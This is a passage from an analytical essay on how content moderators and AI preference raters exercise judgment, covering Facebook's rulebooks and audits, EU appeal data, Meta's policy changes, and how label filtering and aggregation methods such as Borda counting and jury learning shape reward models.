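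Around 2010, Facebook gave a group of moderators in India a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual. Only the last line asked for their own reaction, telling them to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, that line had led them to remove photos of open-mouth kissing, which Facebook allowed. Facebook noticed the mistakes almost at once. Jud Hoffman, then the company's global policy manager, called these decisions incorrect, though the moderators may have been reporting their feelings accurately.

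The rulebook kept growing, and by 2017 it included more than 100 manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, according to a *Guardian* investigation published in The Irish Times as *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence*. In December 2018 the *New York Times* obtained more than 1,400 pages. According to its account, quoted in Gruber (2018), several dozen Facebook employees met every other Tuesday morning to set the rules, then sent them to more than 7,500 moderators, a number that Facebook later put at about 15,000. Facebook (2018) objected that its rules weren't secret, because it had published its internal enforcement guidelines earlier that year. It also denied that the changes were ad hoc, and listed "new trends that our reviewers see" among the reasons for making them. Moderators therefore had some influence on the rules, in the role Coyne calls evidence, but the policy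 staff decided what to do with their reports.

More detailed rules reduced the need for judgment but did not remove it, as expected from the argument from open texture. One leaked rule treated a threat as credible if it included three of four details: time, place, method and target. "I'm going to stab Lisa H. at the frat party" has a method, a target and a place, so it counts as credible. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve has a method, a target and a time, but the manual lists it as not credible. The rule requires a target that is "not impossible to carry out", so the moderator must also judge what the writer could really do, which is harder when the target is a football stadium than when it is a planet.

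The rules on violent images had a similar problem. *Facebook's Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) describes three options: leave the image alone, mark it as disturbing or remove it. Facebook generally allowed videos of violent deaths because they could raise public awareness, but not when they were posted out of sadism or to celebrate the violence. To apply this exception, a moderator had to infer from a caption why a stranger had posted a video.

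Facebook generally let the person reporting a post decide whether it was bullying. Moderators couldn't see the history between two people, so the company generally removed a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that some people abused this policy, but never knew whether it was the right choice.

### Inside the queue

A moderator's work usually begins when a user reports a post and picks a reason from a menu. Software uses the reason to set the post's priority and places it in a queue. Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie, whom Klonick cites, point out that reporting helps a platform get through a huge volume of posts and also defend its removals, since users asked for them.

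At Facebook, as Klonick describes it, most posts went to the lowest of three tiers of moderators, who typically worked in call centers in countries such as India, the Philippines and Ireland. The moderator identified which parts of the post were relevant under the rules, then checked it against the list of banned content and the exceptions. The moderator could remove the post, leave it up or send it to a supervisor. The leaked manuals required moderators to send certain content to a supervisor regardless of their own judgment, including credible threats, Holocaust denial and maps of Kurdistan. Moderators often had ten seconds to decide, according to Reuters' *Facebook leaked documents show types of content it allows* (2017), which relied on the *Guardian*'s reporting.

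Facebook often gave the same post to several moderators in the lowest tier. If they disagreed, a second-tier moderator decided. The second tier also checked random samples of the lowest tier's decisions. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters formed the top tier, and one former supervisor said there weren't many levels between them and the people in the call centers. A moderator with doubts could therefore pass a hard case to someone closer to the people who wrote the rule, as InstructGPT's contractors could through their chat room. But a moderator who feels sure of how to read an unclear rule won't pass the case up.

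The audits produce an accuracy score for each moderator. Casey Newton's 2019 article *The Trauma Floor*, about a contractor's office in Phoenix, gave the target as 95%. Suppose a moderator gets 95% of posts right and an auditor checks 50 of her decisions each week. Three mistakes in the sample would lower her score to 94%, and she would have three or more in about 46% of weeks by chance. She therefore has good reason to avoid unusual decisions, even ones she could defend.

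When the rules don't settle a case, the auditor's answer still counts as correct, just as a gold label does. The moderator can then protect her score only by predicting the auditor's choice, though the auditor may have found the post just as puzzling.

### Two posts from 2017

In 2017 ProPublica compared two decisions under the leaked rules. Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, had written about "radicalized" Muslims: "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them." Facebook's moderators left the post up. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist in Boston, had written: "All white people are racist." Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

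Delgado's case was simple under the rules, which prohibited content that degraded people on the basis of a protected category such as race. "All white people" is a group defined by race, and calling everyone in it racist is degrading. A moderator applying the rules had no obvious reason to ask whether Delgado was making a political argument or whether white Americans needed the same protection as other groups.

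For Higgins's post, the moderator had to consider hate speech and threats separately. Religion was a protected category too, but ProPublica explained that Facebook didn't protect a subgroup defined partly by an unprotected trait, such as radicalized Muslims. The post therefore didn't break the hate speech rule. It also didn't count as a credible threat under the older test, which Facebook may have changed by 2017, because it named a loosely defined target but no time, place or specific method.

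Many people would consider a call to kill more harmful than an accusation of racism. A moderator who thought so could escalate the post, but following the rules meant leaving it up. These decisions are good evidence for the instrument view, because the moderators' own sense of harm does not easily explain them. The same type of rule allowed "I hate Islam" and prohibited "I hate Muslims", because Facebook allowed attacks on institutions, including religions, but not on their members.

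The moderator still had to interpret the phrase "radicalized Muslims", which some writers use for a small number of extremists and others use as an insult to Muslims in general. The rule about subgroups applies only to the first meaning. A team that always took the phrase literally would decide consistently and score well in audits, but someone would first have had to choose that reading.

### Routines that become the policy

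The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that the people who apply a policy partly make it. He was writing about police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who have more cases than they can handle and goals that are often vague or conflicting. They cope by developing routines, and those routines become the policy that the public experiences. For example, if welfare staff sort applicants by first impressions, that is the policy applicants experience, even if the office promises to assess each person individually.

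Moderators who have ten seconds to judge a two-minute video might skip to the middle and the end. Facebook's rule about violent videos would then, in practice, apply only to those parts, although nobody at headquarters chose that. Raters who compare two long chat answers might take similar shortcuts, such as reading only the first paragraph of each.

Moderators are easier to supervise than the workers Lipsky described. A police officer decides what to do on a street where no superior is watching, while a moderator works on a computer that can record every decision. A supervisor checks a sample of those decisions, and a contractor can dismiss people with low scores. Audits should expose a shortcut that often produces wrong answers. They are less likely to expose one that the auditors also use, or one that settles unclear cases in a consistent direction, since those answers aren't plainly wrong.

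Klonick also makes a psychological argument that training works. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public decided legal problems that contained irrelevant but politically charged details. Judges largely agreed with one another, and lawyers did too, to a lesser degree. Students and the public tended to follow their political views. Klonick concludes that people can learn to apply rules neutrally within a particular field, as Facebook had found. This stretches the evidence, because judges and lawyers have years of legal education and practice, and the experiments didn't include moderators.

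Moderators also have opinions about the rules. According to MyJoyOnline's version of the *Guardian* story, many were concerned that some policies were inconsistent and peculiar, and found those on sexual content the most confusing. One moderator told Sarah T. Roberts, in an interview for *Behind the Screen* (2019), that he had repeatedly protested in policy meetings because his company did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. He could put his view to the people who wrote the rules, but they were free to ignore it.

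Gillespie argues in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is an essential part of what a platform offers its users. If he is right, moderators together make a large part of the product. But the man who objected to blackface shows that moderators can be contributors without being constituents with a say.

### Who made the decisions that users appeal

Appeals may be an imperfect measure of how often moderators depart from the rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge a platform's decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them in the law's first two years. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own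 terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal, so most disputes were presumably about a company's own rules.

But software makes many of these decisions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU between January and June 2025, about 81% of them automated. (Meta owns Facebook and Instagram.) Nearly half of the total was spam, which hardly anyone needs to look at. The share is much lower for rules that depend on context:

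| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

The last three rows leave about 2.2 million removals in six months that Meta did not count as automated. Human judgment therefore still matters most for the rules that are hardest to reduce to simple, observable criteria. But the Commission's 30% figure covers many platforms and doesn't separate people's mistakes from software's.

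Independent bodies overturn platforms' decisions even more often. In the first half of 2025, they handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for cases in which the body could review the content. The rate was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for potentially harmful posts they had left up.

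Moderation can be wrong far less than half the time and still produce these rates, because people are more likely to challenge a decision that looks wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of the company's removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals and 10 are mistakes. If users appeal four of the mistakes and nine of the correct removals, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse four of 13, or 31%, which is similar to the Commission's rate. One weakness of Meta's estimate is that the company is measuring the accuracy of its own removals.

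A reversal on appeal shows that the first moderator's reading wasn't final. Like a disagreement between raters, it can have several causes. One cause specific to appeals is that the user may have supplied context the first moderator lacked.

Meta has also given up some of its control. The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, includes academics, media veterans and figures from civil society. Dawn explains that the Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, while its recommendations about the rules do not. In 2026 the Board found that a deepfake of a local politician in the UK contained hate speech against refugees, and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to implementing 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered, or to exploring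 whether it can, which requires very little of the company.

The Board has what Coyne calls authority, at least over individual posts, because Meta must follow its rulings even if Meta's staff still disagree. But Meta gave this power to prominent outsiders and none of it to the moderators who apply the rules every day. The independent organization that Bai and colleagues proposed would have left their crowdworkers in the same position.

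### When Meta rewrote the rules

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. The changes included looser rules on hateful conduct, which allowed users, for example, to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender. If moderators applied the company's idea of harm rather than their own, removals should have fallen.

The Danish publication *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after its policy changes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that enforcement mistakes in the United States dropped by more than 75%. That drop doesn't necessarily mean the remaining decisions were more accurate. A company that goes from 100 removals with 20 mistakes to 25 removals with five has cut its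 mistakes by 75%, but a fifth of its removals are still wrong.

Neither figure is a clean test of moderators, because Meta also changed how it used automation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the continued fall in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Turning off a program that removes posts would reduce the totals even if every moderator ignored the new rules. To isolate the moderators' response, Meta would have to give them the same posts before and after the change, without any software deciding first.

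A less famous change later that year is more informative. Meta estimates how much violating content people see by having reviewers label samples. In the last quarter of 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said the increase was only apparent and came from changes to reviewers' training and workflow that affected how they labeled the samples. It had given the same explanation a quarter earlier for increases in several categories, including bullying on Facebook.

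Nudity is supposed to be one of the easier subjects, since moderators can usually see whether a picture contains it. If Meta's explanation is right, even these labels depended heavily on how the company trained its reviewers and organized their work, not just on the published rule. The reviewers may have been overlooking violations or reading the rule more leniently than Meta wanted. Either way, Meta changed their labels by changing their training and how their work was organized, which supports the instrument view. It also means that outsiders who read a developer's complete written guidelines would learn only part of what it had asked its raters to do.

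### Google's search quality raters

Google's search quality raters, another large group employed through outside contractors, apply a public rulebook of more than 150 pages. They rate how well a web page serves its purpose and how well a search result meets the searcher's needs. Both scales require judgment, but the rulebook explains them with many worked examples.

Google says raters' scores don't directly affect where a page appears in search results. The company uses them to measure how well search is working and to compare possible changes, and has likened them to the feedback cards that diners fill in at a restaurant.

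Raters can still affect rankings indirectly. Suppose Google tests two versions of its ranking system, and raters prefer the results of the one that favors official health sites over patient forums. Google can reject that version, but if it adopts it, the raters have helped to move thousands of pages they never saw. In his 2025 ruling on remedies, Amit Mehta, the federal judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google, described a closer connection, identifying human raters' scores as part of the data used to train RankEmbed, one of Google's ranking models. This is compatible with Google's claim about individual pages, but a score used to train a model resembles a preference label more than a feedback card.

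### A removed post and a training label

A moderator's decision concerns a particular post. Facebook can record who made the decision and under which rule, and the post's author can appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the post goes back up. A decision can also affect other posts, because Facebook's software finds copies of posts that reviewers have already judged and usually removes those too. But the company can trace the copies to the original decision and, in principle, restore them all.

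The contrast is less clear in Meta's newer systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing an AI system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before using the system. Other staff train the systems, and people still make the most complex decisions, including those on final appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled. The reviewers' judgments therefore help determine which system will handle millions of posts they will never see. Users can still appeal that system's decisions about their own posts.

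A preference label can't be appealed and reversed the way a moderation decision can. When a rater picks the ibuprofen answer that names a painkiller, training combines that choice with thousands of others, and the effect may appear in a conversation about antihistamines a year later. The developer can delete the label from its dataset, but that doesn't change the model unless the developer retrains it. The person asking about antihistamines isn't told that a rater once made a relevant decision, and can appeal only the answer on the screen.

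## What the developer controls before and after labeling

Besides deleting labels, a developer controls what its raters contribute by choosing, testing and coaching them, and it can dismiss them. After labeling, it can correct or filter the labels, decide how much each one counts, and refuse to release the resulting model. A supporter of the instrument view can therefore admit that raters use their own judgment and still deny that they decide anything, because the developer chooses which of their judgments to keep.

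This reply works even if no guidelines could settle every case. But a developer can choose only among judgments it can examine, and most of its controls give it just a small sample or a single score.

### Hiring tests and gold labels

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors partly for how well they matched its researchers. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers did the same two tasks and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. OpenAI set "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively.

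Coyne treats the 75% cutoff as evidence that OpenAI wanted raters to extend its staff's judgment. It probably did, but a candidate could meet that cutoff while disagreeing with the staff on a whole category of questions. Suppose 20 of 100 test items concern medical or legal advice. A candidate who contradicts the researchers on all 20 and matches them on everything else scores 80% and passes.

Luck also affects who passes a short test. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a model that predicts which AI-generated images people will prefer. To qualify, its raters had to judge 20 pairs of images, taken from a set of 600 pairs labeled by 20 professional artists, and match the artists' labels on at least 16. A candidate who matches the artists' labels 80% of the time would have about a 63% chance of passing, while one who matches them 70% of the time would have about a 24% chance.

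A gold label can test a rater's attention or their agreement with the developer, depending on the item. In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), raters judged images of how clothes would look on a person. Each rater's 50 tasks included five dummy tasks with obvious answers, and the researchers removed anyone who failed them. This catches inattentive raters without testing their taste. If a developer used the ibuprofen pair as a gold item, with A as the correct answer, a careful rater who thinks a chat model should never name a drug would fail along with the people clicking at random.

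### Coaching and dismissal

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their summary labelers closely after hiring them. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. They held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler on a video call. To check whether the labelers' standards were changing, they included in most batches comparisons between summaries by the same early model and summaries written by Reddit users. The rate at which labelers preferred each kind stayed roughly constant.

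Even so, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Firing labelers gave the researchers more control over future labels than over past ones. They trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected, presumably including those from people they had since fired. They also found that leaving out the labelers who agreed with them least did not help.

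The researchers also chose between reward models using only the labels most likely to match their own choices, a control that labelers would hardly have noticed. Labelers rated their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the researchers worked out how high this confidence had to be for the labeler's choices to match theirs 80% of the time, and they compared reward models only on labels above that threshold. The remaining labels could still affect what a reward model learned, but not which one the researchers picked.

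### Correcting labels one at a time

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers on 73% of the training data, so a researcher would have chosen differently on about 27%. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 labels would contain about 27,000 that a researcher would change. If staff recheck a random 2,000 labels (2%), they will correct about 540 and leave about 26,460 that they would have changed.

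Staff can improve on this by choosing what to recheck. Suppose a program flags doubtful labels, and staff would change 60% of them. Rechecking 2,000 flagged labels would correct 1,200 but leave 25,800 uncorrected.

Many of these labels are not clearly mistakes. On the comparisons OpenAI used to measure agreement, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If that rate held across the whole dataset, a second researcher checking the 2,000 rechecked labels would disagree with about 540 of them, as many as before the first researcher's corrections. The corrections would have replaced the labelers' judgment with one researcher's, without bringing the labels closer to a view that the staff share.

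A supporter of the instrument view can reply that staff don't need to correct every label. If staff find in their 2,000 checks that raters keep choosing the longer answer, one new sentence in the guidelines could change thousands of future labels. This is probably the most efficient control a developer has. But it works only on patterns that staff notice, and the old labels stay in the dataset unless someone replaces or removes them.

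### Filters in recent preference datasets

Software can filter far more labels than staff can recheck. The virtual try-on project started with 1,149,144 ratings. The researchers removed raters who failed the dummy tasks, gave the same response on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This left 480,412 ratings. They then dropped questionnaires with low agreement, leaving 431,800 ratings, about 38% of the original total.

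Average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of the discarded ratings must have been careless, but the increase doesn't show how many. Removing people who disagree, and questions that people disagree about, would raise alpha even if everyone had been careful.

Other projects filter the items rather than the people. Because taste in images is subjective, *HPSv3* set no fixed standard for its raters, and nine to 19 of them judged each pair. But it used only pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95% for training. If that means the share of raters who agreed, a single dissenter was enough to exclude a pair, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus and another 23% because the criteria for judging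 them were too vague or too specific.

These filters can remove disagreements between people who are each sure of their answer, not only pairs that are too close to call. *PADMÉ* (2026), which concerns data for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, reports evidence of this from 150 pairs that three people had judged. Annotators agreed more when all three felt certain (an alpha of 0.545) than when at least one was unsure (0.270). But the project's automatic filters tended to discard pairs on which people had split, rather than pairs they had found difficult.

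Removing a disputed pair leaves the dispute unresolved. Suppose raters split over whether a chat model should name a painkiller, and the developer drops every pair that raises the question. Users will still ask about painkillers, and the reward model will score the answers by generalizing from pairs on which raters agreed, perhaps about recipes or bicycle repair. Neither the raters nor the staff will have decided what it should reward in these cases.

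A developer can check for carelessness without penalizing unusual opinions. For *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset about how attractive people find images, researchers had people rate some images twice. They removed people whose two ratings differed far more than average and people who gave nearly every image the same score. These checks and a minimum response time reduced the annotators from 145 to 129 and the ratings from 99,901 to 87,836. People with unusual tastes could stay if they rated the images consistently. Repeat ratings are worth collecting because Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people gave an identical answer scores that differed by as much as 90 points.

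*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how researchers checked raters' reasons while building a preference dataset. During the main phase, raters explained 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors reviewed the quality of the explanations. The researchers removed raters whose explanations were copied and pasted, seemed to be written with an AI tool, or were repeatedly poor. A rater could disagree with everyone else and keep her job if she explained her choices well, but the auditors decided what counted as a good explanation.

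In the largest of these projects, most of the filtering happened without people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. At first, people checked and labeled a small "gold" set, with help from search engines and AI assistants. Language models labeled a larger "silver" set, using similar gold pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and then looked for more pairs like those it had found difficult. How many they looked for depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

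k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A gold pair led to one new pair if the reward model assigned a 90% probability to the answer the annotator had chosen, and to eight if it scored the other answer higher. An annotator's label therefore had the most influence where the reward model had not learned to predict it.

After eight rounds and about a million pairs, human annotators took no further part. The researchers used language models and two reward models to determine which of the remaining pairs to keep and which to relabel. They had trained one reward model only on human-verified labels and chosen the other for its accuracy on the gold set. The researchers controlled the process, but the annotators' judgments had shaped the models used for selection. Similarly, when a filter removes raters for disagreeing with the majority, the other raters determine what the majority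 is.

### How pooled labels choose a winner

After filtering, the developer still has to turn many people's labels into one score for each answer. Developers usually pool the labels and train the reward model without information about who gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if a developer fits the Bradley–Terry formula to such data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to an alternative.

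Suppose five raters rank three answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A names another painkiller, the gentler answer B refers the user to a doctor, and a new answer C curtly refuses to discuss medicine. Three raters rank them A, B, C. The other two think a chat model should never name a drug and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
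| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative. But B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C, so the reward model gives B the highest score. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, which means the reward model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% would.

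If the developer had never included C, A would have won. The developer controls which answers raters compare, but a researcher who adds a curt refusal for variety probably won't realize that this could change how the other two rank. Borda isn't necessarily a bad rule. A developer might choose B on purpose, because every rater ranks it first or second, while two raters rank A last. But the instrument view requires the developer to have made that choice, and in ordinary training the formula determines the outcome.

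The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the Borda count is only a guide to what happens.

Collecting one label per comparison, as OpenAI usually did, also hides disagreement among labelers. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven labelers compared two summaries of a post by a nervous bride. One summary wrongly said she was having doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the general point. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. A single label would have recorded one summary as the winner without showing that the labelers were split.

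Comparisons also leave out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chat model that advises students applying to college, most of them from well-off families. Most customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the model to mention it less. If mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one point for each of 80 students and raises it by ten points for each of 20 others, the total benefit rises by 120 points, yet the answer that mentions the grant loses the comparison 80 to 20. The researchers proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

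Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the three supporters of A pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. But they would need a good idea of how the others would vote, which raters seldom have.

### Choosing whose labels count

A developer can look for hidden disagreement by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. They tried it on Anthropic's data, where raters had labeled half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's training data didn't identify which half a pair came from. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method gave 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53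 for the two combined, and the lower combined result showed that the labels followed different standards.

The developer still has to decide what to do about the conflict. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a chat model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. Another version of the distributional method did so 32.1% of the time, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, so that the harshest judgments counted most. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either scoring method. The raters' labels hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from the researchers' choice of a more cautious scoring method.

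Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of whose judgment counts explicit. As Coyne describes it, the method models every annotator in a dataset separately, and the user then chooses which people or groups determine the result and in what proportions. Suppose 80% of disabled annotators and 40% of other annotators would call a comment toxic. A jury of 12 with two disabled members would produce an average of 5.6 votes for "toxic", just short of a majority. With six disabled members, the average would be 7.2, which is a majority.

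Coyne counts jury learning as an example of authority because it gives weight to people for who they are. But he also thinks raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and in jury learning the developer picks the jury. The jurors also don't read the comment being judged. The method predicts their votes from their labels on other comments. A defendant would have little reason to respect a verdict if the prosecutor had chosen the jurors and then guessed their votes.

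Jury learning lets critics see the proportions and object to them. When a developer pools labels in the usual way, the proportions depend on who did the most work, as when roughly 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's data. Some methods adjust the weights automatically. Coyne discusses one, a 2024 method from Ramesh and colleagues, that gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. The developer still has to decide which groups to recognize.

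### Raters' part in writing the guidelines

The argument from control is most convincing if the developer has its own standard and uses it to select among the raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues developed their standard partly by working with raters. They compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for everyone else. For a separate task, in which labelers scored summaries for qualities such as accuracy and coverage, a small group tried the instructions first, and the researchers then added a section answering the group's common questions.

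OpenAI's researchers similarly amended their instructions for InstructGPT to fix confusing or inconsistent parts, and as they better understood what they wanted to measure. This fits Hart's point that rule-makers work out some of their aims only when a case forces them to. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models wrote a separate guideline for each pair, and human annotators edited and verified the guidelines for the gold set.

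Checking labels can also change the staff's minds. Stiennon's labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the highlights the news site had published as a summary. This surprised the researchers, who examined 143 of these judgments for errors. They could have overruled the labelers, but they agreed with them after reading the explanations for the 20 cases in which labelers had favored the opening sentences most strongly. Thirteen of the published summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

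None of this gave labelers a right to set the rules. The researchers decided which disagreements to resolve and how. But if raters' questions and judgments helped form the standard, the developer can't cite it as proof that all the judgment was its own.

### Whether a veto amounts to authorship

The developer's most drastic control is to reject the finished model and train another. But accepting a model doesn't make the developer the author of its behavior, just as a US president who could have vetoed a bill doesn't become its author by signing it. Rejecting a model also gives little control over details, because a developer that dislikes one habit has to reject the rest of the model's behavior too, or find out which labels or instructions caused the habit. And it can only object to habits that its tests or users reveal.

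Selection is sometimes a form of authorship, though. A photographer who exhibits ten of her 1,000 pictures is the author of the exhibition, even if a timer took every picture. She looked at them all, had an idea of what she wanted, and could have chosen others. OpenAI's researchers came close to this kind of authorship when they picked the better summary in a training example and explained their choice to new labelers. They did nothing similar for most of the labels. Staff who recheck 2,000 of 100,000 labels have chosen the people and the procedure that produced the other 98,000, but they haven't chosen those labels.

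A supporter of the instrument view could reply that it doesn't matter who the author is. A newspaper is responsible for a reader's letter that it prints, but the reader gets no say in running the newspaper. This argument is better than claiming that the developer decides everything, because it recognizes that part of the model's judgment came from raters and still makes the developer responsible for the whole model. It leaves open whether raters who settle questions that affect millions of users have a stronger claim to a say than someone who writes a letter.

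If a company hires raters who agree with its staff, filters out those who dissent and then announces that its raters chose the model's values, it is still responsible for harm the model causes and can't blame the raters. Coyne calls this kind of misattribution "responsibility laundering".

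## What raters' own judgment leaves in the trained model

A developer that never looks at most of its labels might still get the model it wanted, if any competent team would have produced much the same labels. It could test this by changing only the raters and comparing the resulting models. No large laboratory appears to have published a full version of this experiment for a commercial chat model. OpenAI ran a partial version in 2022, and university researchers ran a fuller one on small models in 2025.

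### InstructGPT's left-out contractors

OpenAI's results suggest that raters are close to interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of contractors left out of the training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors included in it and 50% for guessing.

The people who rated InstructGPT's outputs didn't vary very much. In a team of about 40 contractors, 19 answered a survey about themselves, and of these almost nine in ten had a university degree and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The extra contractors who judged the model without having helped to train it came from the same suppliers as the original ones. At least 96% of the data was in English.

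The design could also miss a real difference between kinds of people. Suppose 20 of the 40 contractors had been nurses and 20 office workers, and each of the five groups had four of each. A reward model trained on four groups would learn from 16 nurses and 16 office workers, then be tested on a fifth group with the same mix. It would predict that group's choices about as well as those of the groups it was trained on, even if a team of only nurses would have produced a different chat model. To detect such a difference, researchers have to group raters by the trait they want to study.

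### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five requests with a chat model's answers, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. Everyone saw the same short definitions. Toxicity, for example, meant language showing "rudeness, disrespect, threats, or attacks" on particular groups.

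The groups rated the answers differently. The abstract reports that men found them 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants for emotional awareness. These percentages compare odds, so they sound larger than they are. If women called half of the answers toxic, an 18% reduction in the odds would mean that men called about 45% of them toxic. If White participants called half of the answers emotionally aware, Black participants would say so of about 59%. For conservatives compared with liberals, the figure would be 56%. (The abstract gives conservatives a difference of 27.9% on emotional awareness, but this is the result for sensitivity. The correct figure is about 27%.)

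Many other differences were not significant. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities, although they read the answers in different languages. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 such effects and found seven significant ones. All seven had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce roughly one p-value that small in 70 estimates, so most of the seven effects are probably real.

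The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings on each side. They repeated this with seven small language models and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, score the trained models' answers. They also varied how they processed the ratings while keeping the same raters. The table gives the resulting differences, and negative numbers mean less toxicity.

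| What changed | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal raters instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female raters instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | Toxicity | −0.139 |

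Changing the raters changed the model, which is evidence that raters are not interchangeable. The researchers describe the first three differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and each was statistically significant when they pooled the seven models. The effects were also narrow. Replacing men's toxicity ratings with women's did not significantly change emotional awareness, and changing who rated emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity.

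The developer's own choices affected toxicity more than the change from men to women did. Training on all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Majority voting may have done worse partly because it turns about three ratings of each answer into one and so leaves less data, but averaging also leaves one per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. An average gives some weight to a person who found an answer toxic when two others didn't, while a majority vote ignores that person. Keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters had disagreed about some 85% of the answers, so this method had very little left to train on.

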